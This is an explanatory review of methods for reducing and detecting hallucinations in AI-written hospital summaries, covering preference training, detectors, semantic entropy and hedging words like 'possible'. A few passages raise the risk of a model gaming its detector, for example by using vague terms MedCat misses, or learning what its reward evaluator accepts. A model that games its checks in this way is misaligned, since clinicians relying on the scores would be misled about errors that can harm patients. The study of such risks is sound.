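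## Does training a model to prefer faithful summaries work?

A model can also learn from pairs of summaries of the same record, one more faithful than the other. Training makes the better summary more likely and the worse one less likely. In the most relevant test on hospital records, this training roughly halved the number of hallucinations, but the test was small and contradictions were no less common.

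Ordinary fine-tuning never shows the model a wrong answer to compare with the right one. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the fine-tuning loss also doesn't distinguish a hallucination from a minor grammatical error.

### Calibration tuning

Adams and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, with models that are now long out of date. For the hospital data, the models wrote the "hospital course" part of the discharge summary from the patient's earlier notes. There were 41,705 examples for training and 1,861 for testing. After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers trained the better model, PRIMERA, on sets of four candidate summaries. They tried two kinds of loss, one for relevance (resemblance to the doctor's summary) and one for faithfulness.

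The relevance version uses a ranking loss. Two fine-tuned models write ten summaries each, and software picks four and ranks them by ROUGE and BERTScore against the doctor's summary. For every pair in which candidate i ranks above candidate j:

ranking loss = max(0, f(j) − f(i) + (j − i) × margin)

Here f is the average log-probability the model gives a candidate's tokens. The loss is zero once the better candidate's f is higher by at least the margin. The researchers set the margin to 0.001 for adjacent ranks, and it grows with the distance between ranks. If the best candidate has an f of −0.50 and the second best −0.48, the loss is 0.021, and training raises the best candidate's f and lowers the other's until the best candidate's f is higher by 0.001.

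The faithfulness version uses a contrastive loss, with two good summaries and two bad ones per record. The model turns each summary into a vector, and for a pair of good summaries i and j:

contrastive loss = −log [exp(sim(i, j) ÷ τ) ÷ sum over bad summaries k of exp(sim(i, k) ÷ τ)]

The function sim measures how similar two vectors are, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when the good summaries' vectors move closer together or the bad summaries' vectors move away from them. This changes how the model represents good and bad summaries, which is meant to help it write better ones, but unlike the ranking loss, it doesn't directly lower the probability of writing a bad summary.

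### Making bad summaries on purpose

Adams and colleagues used the doctor's own text and GPT-3's paraphrases of it as the good summaries. They made the bad ones by damaging the doctor's text with software. Suppose a doctor wrote, "She went home with three more days of doxycycline."

| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Swap in a term from the same record | She went home with three more days of metformin. |
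| Swap in a term from another patient's record | She went home with three more days of warfarin. |
| Hide a phrase and let a language model fill the gap | She went home with a ten-day course of doxycycline. |

The researchers swapped terms only within a category, such as one treatment for another or one test for another. They swapped either half or all of the terms and numbers in a summary, and hid either 25% or 75% of its noun phrases. A language model trained on biomedical text then filled the gaps with words that fit the sentence, so the filled gaps tend to be more plausible than the swaps.

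The doctors' summaries in the hospital data often contained facts missing from the notes, so some of the "good" examples were unfaithful. The models could also read at most 4,096 tokens, while the average record had about 8,200, so a summary could include a fact from the part of the notes that the model never received.

### Relevance against faithfulness

The researchers tried nine ways of choosing good and bad summaries for the contrastive loss. On the hospital data, all nine raised the automatic faithfulness score, by 0.24 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, an average summary written after training would score higher than about 59% of those written before it. Relevance fell in five of the nine cases, by as much as 0.33.

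Some conflict is expected because a model that stops copying doctors' unsupported statements will resemble their summaries less. Adams and colleagues suggest another cause. A damaged summary shares most of its words with the doctor's text, often more than a paraphrase does, so training the model to avoid damaged summaries can also push it away from the doctor's wording.

But relevance and faithfulness don't always conflict. Training for relevance raised the hospital faithfulness score in 11 of 14 cases, perhaps because the model was learning from its own summaries, which copied more from the notes than the doctors' did. The researchers also chose sets of candidate summaries in which the more relevant ones tended to be more faithful. Training on these sets raised the hospital scores by 0.09 for relevance and 0.33 for faithfulness.

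The faithfulness score is hard to interpret for hospital summaries. One of its three parts, FactScore, estimates whether sentences in the record support each summary sentence. It averaged 0.52 on the doctors' summaries and on every type of damaged summary, even those with all their medical terms swapped. A measure that can't detect errors inserted on purpose is unlikely to detect a real improvement. The other two parts could still detect one, but they may also reward copying.

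Experts checked only summaries of chemistry papers. Across 25 papers, summaries from the most faithful version of the model averaged 1.90 errors each, 41% fewer than the 3.24 after ordinary fine-tuning. The chemists ranked these summaries only slightly lower for relevance (an average rank of 2.12 against 2.04, where 1 is best), although their automatic relevance score had dropped by 0.23 standard deviations. So calibration tuning can reduce real errors with little loss of relevance, but nobody counted errors in the hospital summaries.

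### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), also from 2023, has largely taken over this role. It uses pairs of summaries and a frozen copy of the model from before training:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the better summary) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse summary)])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Before training, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the better summary becomes twice as likely and the worse summary half as likely, the bracket is log 4. With a β of 0.1, the loss drops to 0.626.

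The loss would drop by the same amount if the better summary became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid the worse summary without making it more likely to write the better one. What the model writes instead depends on what else it has learned.

The kind of errors in the preference pairs matters. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested this outside medicine with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made the worse summary in each pair by replacing names and other facts, adding unsupported content, or both. With replaced facts alone, the faithfulness score was 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 from ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a little unsupported content to those summaries raised the score to 0.77, but adding a lot left it at 0.71.

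DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrank in larger models, from 0.04 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 1.5 billion and none at 3 or 7 billion. But ordinary fine-tuning raised faithfulness at every size, which suggests that the study's reference summaries were fairly clean. Doctors' summaries are not, so preference training can help more in medicine.

### Pairs made by an editor

Mishra and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as editors to make training pairs for discharge summaries. The editor either made a doctor's summary worse or tried to improve a weak model's summary. The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 on 5,000 examples. For 50 summaries, two medical students compared the results with those of ordinary fine-tuning, looking for missing or incorrect information, and had to choose the better version each time.

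DPO with summaries that GPT-4 had made worse won 78% of comparisons for GPT-2 but only 60% for Llama 2. If there were 50 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 60% to 40% about one time in five.

The students' preferences and the training pairs also mix hallucinations with omissions. One doctor and two medical students examined the edits behind ten examples and judged that 72% of GPT-4's deletions did the intended damage, compared with 35% of its additions. The paper calls both kinds of damage hallucination, but a deleted fact is an omission. The models may have learned as much about keeping important facts as about avoiding false ones.

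Improving a bad summary was harder than making a good one worse. The annotators preferred GPT-4's improved version to the original only 27% of the time, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten examples. Most of these pairs may therefore have had the worse summary marked as the better one. Llama 2 did clearly worse after training on such pairs than after ordinary fine-tuning. Strangely, GPT-2 still won 72% of its comparisons.

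Researchers disagree about how similar the two summaries in a pair should be. Mishra and colleagues argue that DPO works poorly on near-identical pairs because it rewards many words in the better summary while penalising the same words in the worse one. This can affect only the words after the first difference, since shared words before it cancel out in the formula. They also tested SALT, which lines up the two texts and penalises only the words unique to the worse one. With GPT-4's damaged summaries, SALT won 74% of Llama 2's comparisons and DPO won 60%.

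*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using news articles and Reddit posts. It finds that pairs of similar summaries work better if the labels are accurate enough, since the model can't learn a difference in style instead of a difference in faithfulness. Both conclusions could be right, because SALT may make better use of similar pairs than DPO does.

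### Pairs made with a detector

An editor that inserts errors may not make the same mistakes as the model in training. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, start from the model's own drafts instead:

1. The model writes a summary of a hospital stay for the patient.
2. A detector marks any text that the record doesn't seem to support.
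3. The model receives the record and the marked draft, and removes or corrects the marked text. If the text was right after all, it can keep it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit.
5. The first draft and the revised summary become a pair for DPO, with the revision as the better one.

Steps 1 to 4 are HDSR, which a hospital would run every time it needed a summary. Adding step 5 gives HDSR-PL (PL stands for "preference learning"), after which the model writes each summary in one pass. The researchers tried two detectors. One is MedCat, software that recognises medical concepts and flags those missing from the record. The other is a language model instructed to find errors.

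Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading then marked hallucinations in summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Two clinicians checked each summary independently, and a further step settled any disagreements.

| Version | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
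| Revision with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with the language-model detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training with MedCat pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

These totals almost certainly come from 20 summaries per version, though the paper doesn't give the number. The test set, from Hegselmann and colleagues, covers 20 patients, and every average quality rating by clinicians is a number that 40 whole-number ratings could produce, which fits two raters scoring 20 summaries each. With 20 summaries, the averages are 1.45 hallucinations per summary with a prompt only, 2.85 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 after preference training. The 2.85 is almost the same as the 2.86 that Hegselmann and colleagues found in doctors' own summaries, as we would expect if the model had learned to imitate them.

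Preference training reduced hallucinations by 48% compared with the prompt alone. The paper also reports a 74% reduction compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning had nearly doubled the errors, so a hospital could get much of that reduction by using the prompt alone.

If errors were independent, two equally good versions would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 and 15 about one time in 20. Errors cluster in some summaries, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The evidence for guided revision is weaker still, because chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 and 22 about two times in five. The paper also labels both methods' main results "best", which suggests that the researchers tried several variants and reported the most successful ones, so luck may have made the methods look better than they are.

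Results from two smaller models provide some support. Hallucinations fell with preference training from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3, although only one clinician counted them. The total across all three models fell from 70 to 41. A drop that large would rarely occur by chance, so the method probably works, but its true effect could be much smaller than a 48% reduction.

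GPT-5, with only a prompt, produced 36 hallucinations, more than twice as many as the small model after preference training. But GPT-5's summaries scored higher for relevance (4.08 against 3.90 out of 5) and fluency (4.73 against 4.05). They may have included more details and so had more chances to be wrong, but the paper doesn't report their length. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators had found only nine hallucinations in 20 summaries by the much older GPT-4, so the two groups of annotators probably applied different standards.

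### Why did contradictions stay at eight?

The whole improvement came from unsupported additions, which fell from 21 to 7. Contradictions stayed at 8. These errors matter because a patient can end up reading a wrong dose or duration when the record had the right one.

The way MedCat works partly explains this. If a summary mentions a CT scan and the record doesn't, MedCat can flag "CT scan" as a new concept. But in the pneumonia example from the first section, "Please take it for seven more days" contains no medical concept that is missing from the note. Pairs based on MedCat's flags should therefore teach a model to stop adding diagnoses and drugs, but not to get durations right.

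Hegselmann and colleagues' tests of MedCat fit this explanation fairly well. In model-written summaries, MedCat found 39% of the unsupported conditions and 31% of the unsupported medications, but none of the unsupported times or numbers. It also found 25% of the contradictions, but the set contained only seven, so that figure means little.

However, MedCat's blind spot can't be the whole reason the model didn't learn from the corrections in its training pairs. When Llama revised its test drafts with MedCat's help, only one contradiction remained, and when it revised them without a detector, only two did. If revision worked as well on the training drafts, the revised summaries in the pairs had few contradictions, and the model had plenty of corrections to learn from.

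A more likely reason is that avoiding the two kinds of error requires different skills. A model can avoid many unsupported additions by learning a general habit, such as not naming a hospital department unless the record does. No such habit prevents contradictions, because the model has to get each fact right. During revision, it can compare a finished sentence with the record, but after preference training it writes in one pass. Nobody has tested this explanation. Chance may also have exaggerated the contrast, since a split as uneven as 8 and 1 would occur about one time in 25.

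The detector may also contribute less than the method's name suggests. In Hegselmann and colleagues' tests, only 3.4% of MedCat's flags on model-written summaries were correct. A reviser that followed them all would delete mostly true statements. Llama could keep text it judged correct, so much of the benefit may have come from Llama's own review of the summary. Revision left 25 hallucinations with MedCat and 31 without a detector, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

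Flags might still limit unsupported additions. Without flags, revision raised their number from 21 to 29, and the number involving medications from 1 to 6. The revision prompt includes an instruction to add any important information missing from the draft, and the model may have added information that wasn't in the record.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson address unreliable detectors by keeping a pair of summaries only if two different detectors agree on which is better. Suppose each detector labels 70% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on 58% of pairs, and the agreed label would be right 84% of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58). The gain would be smaller if the detectors tended to make the same mistakes. For example, two detectors that check only for new medical concepts would both miss "seven more days".

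### Revising without training

*AgenticSum* relies entirely on revising each summary as it is produced. Software first selects the sentences of the record that seem most important, and a model drafts a summary from them. The system then flags a summary sentence if the model's attention to the record was low while generating it, or if a language model classifies it as unsupported by the record. The model rewrites the flagged sentences, and the system repeats the cycle until the summary stops changing much.

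On hospital notes, the LLM judge gave the system an average hallucination grade of 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.11 for Llama-3.2-3B alone. The difference is small, and the judge was a small model. The difference was much bigger in the survey, where 23 participants rated the severity of hallucination at about 3.9 for the original drafts and 2.0 for the revised ones. But they saw only three notes, all with drafts that contained hallucinations, and most participants had no medical degree. The survey shows that the system can repair bad drafts, but not how often it helps or whether it makes good drafts worse.

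The design can also cause omissions. The model revises using only the selected sentences, so if the selection step drops the lung nodule, revision can't restore it. The judge's completeness grade rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.43, but the paper states that the system doesn't address subtle omissions.

Preference training takes extra computing time only once, while revision takes it for every summary. A hospital could use both. In Seethakantha and colleagues' results, training mainly removed unsupported additions and revision with MedCat mainly removed contradictions, so a trained model that also revised its drafts might make fewer errors of both kinds. They don't report results for that combination.

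### Pleasing the detector or leaving things out

A model trained on MedCat's flags might just learn to avoid them, for example by replacing medical terms with vague words that MedCat doesn't recognise. Seethakantha and colleagues largely addressed this worry by having clinicians do the final count, since clinicians would also have found an unsupported diagnosis written in everyday language.

The model doesn't seem to have reduced its errors by saying less, since the clinicians' relevance ratings rose from 3.23 with a prompt to 3.90 after preference training. In Hegselmann and colleagues' rating scheme, which the study followed, a 4 means one key fact is missing and a 3 means two are. The summaries seem to have gained key facts, probably because the reviser had instructions to add missing information and the model learned to do the same from the training pairs. A direct count of omissions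 would have been better evidence.

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, built protection against omissions into the training itself. Their model, also Llama-3.1-8B, wrote three visit notes for each doctor-patient conversation. GPT-4o split the notes into claims and checked them, and training made the notes with above-average rewards more likely:

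- precision = the note's claims that the conversation supports ÷ all the note's claims
- recall = the conversation's claims that appear in the note ÷ all the conversation's claims
- reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model rewarded only for precision could score well by writing one safe sentence. With this formula, a note with perfect precision but a recall of 0.05 earns less than 1 point out of 10.

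Training that rewards both faithfulness and completeness can reduce unsupported claims without causing more omissions. On new conversations, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692, so the share of unsupported claims fell by about a third while the notes covered more of the conversation. On ACI-Bench, which the researchers had kept out of training, unsupported claims fell by about a fifth and recall also improved.

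The same evaluator provided both the rewards and these scores, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that evaluator accepts. A separate comparison by GPT-5 gives reason to suspect this, because GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity but chose the two versions about equally often for factuality. The paper's abstract, however, reports a preference on factuality as well, and GPT-5 counted fewer hallucinations in the trained model's notes. The gain in completeness is therefore more certain than the gain in faithfulness, though no clinician checked either.

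### When other preferences get in the way

Preference training pushes a model towards whatever the preferred summaries have in common. Most commercial models go through it before a hospital uses them, with pairs of responses compared on helpfulness, safety and style. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson cite research showing that people who label such pairs often overlook factual errors, even when their instructions mention such errors.

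*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) illustrates the possible harm. The researchers measured a model's preference between faithful and unfaithful summaries, using the same set of summaries at successive stages of its training. On safety-related texts, the preference for faithful summaries dropped sharply at the DPO stage. On other texts, the preference barely dropped at that stage, and by the end of training it was stronger than in the base model.

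The texts were not hospital records, so it is unclear whether summaries of an overdose or a suicide attempt would have the same problem. A hospital could find out by having clinicians check a separate sample of such cases.

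## Can a model's own uncertainty point to the wrong words?

Even after preference training, models make some errors that clinicians have to find. Clinicians could find them faster if software highlighted the words a model was least sure of. A new method for clinical summaries finds unsupported words far more often than chance, but on AI-written summaries it would still miss many of them and flag more supported words than unsupported ones. Uncertainty signals also tend to miss errors that a model makes confidently.

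The doctor's uncertainty is separate from the model's. When a doctor writes "possible pneumonia", the summary should keep the word "possible", but AI-written summaries often drop it.

### Probability, entropy and meaning

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the simplest approach is to flag the improbable ones. But a token can be improbable just because there are several good ways to word the same fact. In the pneumonia example, a model might give 40% to "breathlessness", 35% to "shortness" (of breath) and 20% to "trouble" (breathing). Each is below 50%, although all three lead to the same correct statement. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, warn against a related mistake, which is to confuse the probability of the next word with the probability that a patient has a disease.

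Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

entropy = −sum over all possible tokens of p × log p

If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If four tokens have 25% each, it is 1.39. But the entropy is the same whether those four tokens are synonyms or different drugs.

Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps:

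1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Software calculates the entropy of the groups instead of the tokens.

Suppose we ask a model ten times how long the patient should take doxycycline. If seven of the answers mean "three days" and the other three mean "seven days", the semantic entropy is −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3), or 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

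Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. But Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. A summarising model has its source, so the result may not apply to summaries. *BEACON* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on a different benchmark.

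Long texts are also harder to compare than short answers. Two summaries of the same record can differ because only one mentions metformin, even if the model has no uncertainty about that drug. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single facts, generated questions that each fact would answer, and had the model answer them again. They expect that similar adaptations could work for summaries but did not test any.

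### Removing the record

Another signal needs no repeated answers. Software measures how probable a word is when the model has the patient's record, then measures it again without the record:

change = log(probability with the record) − log(probability without it)

The table uses invented probabilities for the next word after "We gave you" in the pneumonia summary. The note mentions doxycycline but not azithromycin, another common antibiotic.

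| Word | With the note | Without the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxycycline (supported) | 0.80 | 0.05 | log 16 = 2.77 |
| Azithromycin (invented) | 0.04 | 0.20 | log 0.2 = −1.61 |

The note makes the model 16 times as likely to write "doxycycline" and a fifth as likely to write "azithromycin". If the summary contains "azithromycin" anyway, the word probably came from the model's general knowledge of pneumonia.

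The change in a word's probability when the model sees the record can mislead in both directions. Most words in a summary, such as "you" and "the", are easy to predict without the record, so their probability barely changes even when the sentence is correct. A wrong word can also become more likely. The note mentions metformin, so it could raise the probability of "metformin" after "We gave you", although the doctors gave doxycycline for the infection. The change is therefore only a clue to whether the record supports the statement.

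### Reverse Probing

Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, combine this signal with hundreds of others. Their method doesn't require the model to write anything. Software feeds a finished summary through a model twice, with and without the hospital notes, and records up to 454 numbers (features) for each token, or 886 for the largest models. The features fall into four groups:

- how much the record changes the model's predictions, and how probable the neighbouring tokens are
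- how concentrated or spread out the prediction is
- activity inside the model, including how much of its attention goes to the notes
- whether the token is a medical term, and how common it is

A classifier then learns from labelled examples to turn these features into a score from 0 to 1 for each token. The researchers tried two classifiers based on decision trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and the simpler logistic regression. They used six open models, three of them general (Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) and three with extra biomedical training (BioMistral-7B and two sizes of OpenBioLLM).

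The labelled examples came from Hegselmann and colleagues, whose annotators had marked the unsupported facts in 100 doctor-written and 100 AI-generated summaries. Llama 2 and GPT-4 had written the generated ones, so none of the six models was scoring text it had written, and the scores don't measure the writer's uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues distinguish measuring uncertainty from detecting hallucinations, but they trained and tested their classifiers on the annotators' marks, so in practice they built a hallucination detector from uncertainty signals. This could help hospitals, because a small open model could check summaries from a commercial model whose internals are not public.

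The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Flagging more tokens usually finds more of the errors (higher recall), but a smaller share of the flags are correct (lower precision). AUPRC is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 100%. Random flagging would score about equal to the share of unsupported tokens.

| | Doctor-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
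| Unsupported tokens | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| AUPRC of random flagging | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Best existing method for each model | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Reverse Probing, two smaller biomedical models with XGBoost | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Reverse Probing, best result for each of the six models | 0.36 to 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.31 |

The researchers compared Reverse Probing with eight general methods they had adapted to finished summaries. Many performed close to chance. With the two smaller biomedical models, ordinary token entropy had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.54, and adapted semantic entropy had one between 0.54 and 0.64.

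The comparison favours Reverse Probing because it learned from the annotators' marks, while the eight other methods were not trained to predict them. The researchers' version of semantic entropy also differs from the original. They asked a model to explain each summary sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations varied. This may show whether a sentence is clear, but a clear sentence can still be false.

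The paper reports that Reverse Probing scored 2.9 to 6.6 times as high as the best alternative, but only on doctor-written summaries. On AI-generated summaries, which matter more here, it scored 1.1 to 2.1 times as high. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were almost equal (0.19 and 0.18).

The most consistently useful signals measured how removing the record changed the model's predictions. The top feature measured how much the record shifted the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens combined, but it accounted for only 2.7% of the total improvement in the XGBoost classifiers, so the method relies on many weak signals. Features that identify medical terms contributed little.

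Larger models did worse. On doctor-written summaries, the two 70-billion-parameter models scored 0.36 and 0.39, while the smaller models scored 0.50 to 0.60. Xiao and colleagues suspect that larger models are more confident about everything, which would make differences between tokens harder to detect. If so, a newer and bigger model might not help.

### What a reader of the flags would see

A score of 0.23 to 0.29 means that, averaged over the whole curve, about three in four flagged tokens in AI-generated summaries would be false alarms, compared with about one in two in doctor-written summaries. The score is lower for AI-generated summaries partly because errors are rarer in them. Compared with random flagging, the method did better on the AI-generated summaries, scoring 11 to 14 times the chance score, against about 7 times for the doctor-written ones.

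The researchers also report F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as ROUGE-1. It was about 0.31 for these two models on the generated summaries. Suppose precision and recall are both 31% and a 200-token summary has four unsupported tokens. The software would flag about four tokens, but only one of them would be unsupported, and it would miss the other three unsupported tokens. A doctor could check the four flagged tokens in seconds, so the false alarms are a small burden. The missed errors are more dangerous, because a doctor may read the unflagged text less carefully.

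Uncertainty flags could catch whole errors more often than they catch single wrong tokens, because an invented phrase usually has several tokens and one flag may be enough to make a reader check all of it. But the paper gives scores only for single tokens.

The scores are uncertain. The researchers used 80% of each set for training and 20% for testing, so each test set had 20 summaries. At the average rate, 20 generated summaries would contain only about 23 hallucinations. The paper mentions five-fold cross-validation on the test sets without explaining how it worked, and gives no margins of error.

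The 100 summaries in the generated set cover only 20 patients, with five summaries for each. Xiao and colleagues treated each summary as a separate case when they divided the data. If they divided it at random, nearly every test summary had another summary of the same notes in the training set. The classifier may then have learned something about those particular notes, and it could do worse on new patients.

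A hospital would also need labelled data. At the pace of Hegselmann and colleagues' two annotators, labelling 80 summaries would take 32 to 48 hours of work in total, not counting time to discuss disagreements. Both sets come from one Boston hospital and contain one kind of document, so a hospital elsewhere would probably have to label its own examples. The method itself processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes on one powerful graphics chip, while the methods that need repeated outputs took seven to eight hours.

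Xiao and colleagues did not measure confidence calibration. AUROC and AUPRC depend only on how the scores rank the tokens, and the paper doesn't report expected calibration error, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance that the token is unsupported.

### Agreement between repeated radiology reports

Researchers have tested comparing repeated outputs more thoroughly on radiology reports that a model writes from an X-ray image. Writing these reports is harder than summarising text, and the models make far more errors, so the figures don't apply directly to summaries. But they show how useful agreement between samples is for finding errors.

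In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) had a model write one report with little randomness and ten more with greater randomness. GPT-4 then counted how many of the ten supported each sentence in the first report, and software flagged sentences with too little support. For the model MedVersa, the software flagged sentences supported by fewer than six of the ten.

The software flagged 147 hallucinated sentences and 54 correct ones, a precision of 73%. But it missed another 375 hallucinated sentences, so it found only 28% of the total. The researchers had set the threshold to avoid false alarms, and a looser one would have found more errors. Reports with two or more flagged sentences averaged 4.2 hallucinations, but the reports that passed still averaged 1.9.

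Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label which sentences were hallucinated. They found that its labels agreed with clinicians' judgments on 84% of a sample, but acknowledge that using GPT-4 for both tasks may have inflated the results. Entropy based on token probabilities failed to identify hallucinations, which they attribute to the many valid ways to express the same finding.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, also compared each report with ten others, measuring how many of a sentence's findings were missing from them. With the model RaDialog, the most uncertain sentence in a report was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. Disagreement between reports is therefore a better sign of error than agreement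 is of accuracy. The researchers attribute the gap to "confidently hallucinated sentences".

Uncertainty was an especially weak signal of quality for reports involving pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. Its correlation with quality was only −0.08 for these reports, compared with −0.53 across all reports. Wang and colleagues think this is because the condition was rare in the training data. If they are right, the method works worst for unusual findings, where a doctor might need it most.

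Wang and colleagues measured rank calibration, which tests only whether reports with higher uncertainty are worse on average. Their method did well, with an error of 0.015, where 0 is perfect.

### Why models repeat an error

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, show how often errors remain after a consistency check. GPT-4o answered each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times, and the researchers discarded questions with high semantic entropy, meaning those whose answers varied widely in meaning. Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 they kept, but almost a quarter of the answers to those were still wrong.

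Some of those errors may come from a lenient threshold. The threshold was 0.3 on a scale where 15 different answers would score 1.18. If nine answers had one meaning and six had another, the score would be 0.29 and the question would pass. But Wienholt and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-4o confidently repeated a wrong answer. Results were worst on the hardest questions, which asked what was abnormal in an image. GPT-4.1 answered 31 of these 125 questions consistently enough to pass, and only three of those answers were right.

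Repeating a question changes only the random choice of tokens. The model, its training and the input stay the same, so an error that comes from any of these can appear every time. A model whose training biases it toward seven-day antibiotic courses may therefore write "seven" in every summary. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and state that it doesn't help with consistent ones.

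A model can even be confidently wrong about something it can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such errors in question answering, and finds that confidence is a less reliable sign of correctness in models trained to follow instructions, as most chatbots are. *HACK* (2025) finds more confident hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Lower temperatures make a model's outputs more alike, which hides disagreement between them without making them more accurate.

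### When "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia"

The signals above concern the model's uncertainty, but doctors are often uncertain too, and they record their uncertainty with words like "possible", "likely" and "cannot exclude". They may order another scan for a possible diagnosis but go straight to treatment for a definite one.

When a note says "possible pneumonia", a model can drop "possible" from the summary without any sign of uncertainty. The note makes the word "pneumonia" more likely, so it would look well supported. The error is a missing word, which has no probability to measure. Comparing repeated summaries would help only if some kept "possible".

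Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark for this problem from 1,200 discharge summary sections, radiology report sections and pathology reports. Software searched them for words that express certainty or doubt and linked each to a medical term, which produced 9,184 pairs. The researchers sorted the pairs into five levels:

- absent ("no", "denies")
- probable ("likely")
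- possible ("possible", "cannot exclude")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- not asserted, such as something to check for ("rule out")

Three models then each wrote a handoff summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. They did this with a basic prompt and with a longer one that included a warning not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. The table covers only medical terms the software found in the output. "Kept" means the level of certainty stayed the same, and "made definite" means the model removed the doctor's qualifying words.

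| Task and model | Kept | Kept, with warning | Made definite | Made definite, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Handoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Handoff, gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

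With the basic prompt, all three models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. Most changes made statements more certain, and the models made a statement more doubtful in only 1% to 2% of cases. The warning helped with every model and both tasks, but it helped more with handoff summaries than with patient versions. Patients are also less able than clinicians to notice that a diagnosis sounds too certain.

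The longer prompt also told the model not to add facts and to preserve the original level of detail, so the warning may not explain all of the improvement. The models also mentioned more of the source's medical terms with this prompt, with the share rising from 55% to 68% in Claude's handoff summaries. Out of every 100 pairs in the source, about 23 became definite statements with the basic prompt and 17 with the longer one, which is a smaller improvement than the table suggests.

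The true rate of distortion is probably lower than these figures. About 35% of the pairs are plain negations, which express no doubt. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged the level of certainty in the models' output. If they searched for the same phrases as in the source, they would have missed some faithful rewordings. The full list includes "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have", so "you may have pneumonia" could count as a definite statement. "You do not have pneumonia" could too. Plain-language versions often use such wording, which might explain part of their worse results.

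The phrases are also ambiguous. "Possible" and "could be" are listed under two different levels. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) argues that rules can't reliably measure doubt, because the same phrase means different things in different contexts. Two of the benchmark's authors checked 891 pairs by hand and judged 82% correct.

Even so, the problem is very likely real. Three models leaned strongly towards certainty, and the warning reduced this in each. The problem would be hard to detect with BERTScore. For Gemini's handoff summaries, the warning raised the share of pairs with the right level of certainty by 17 percentage points, but BERTScore rose only from 84.7 to 86.5.

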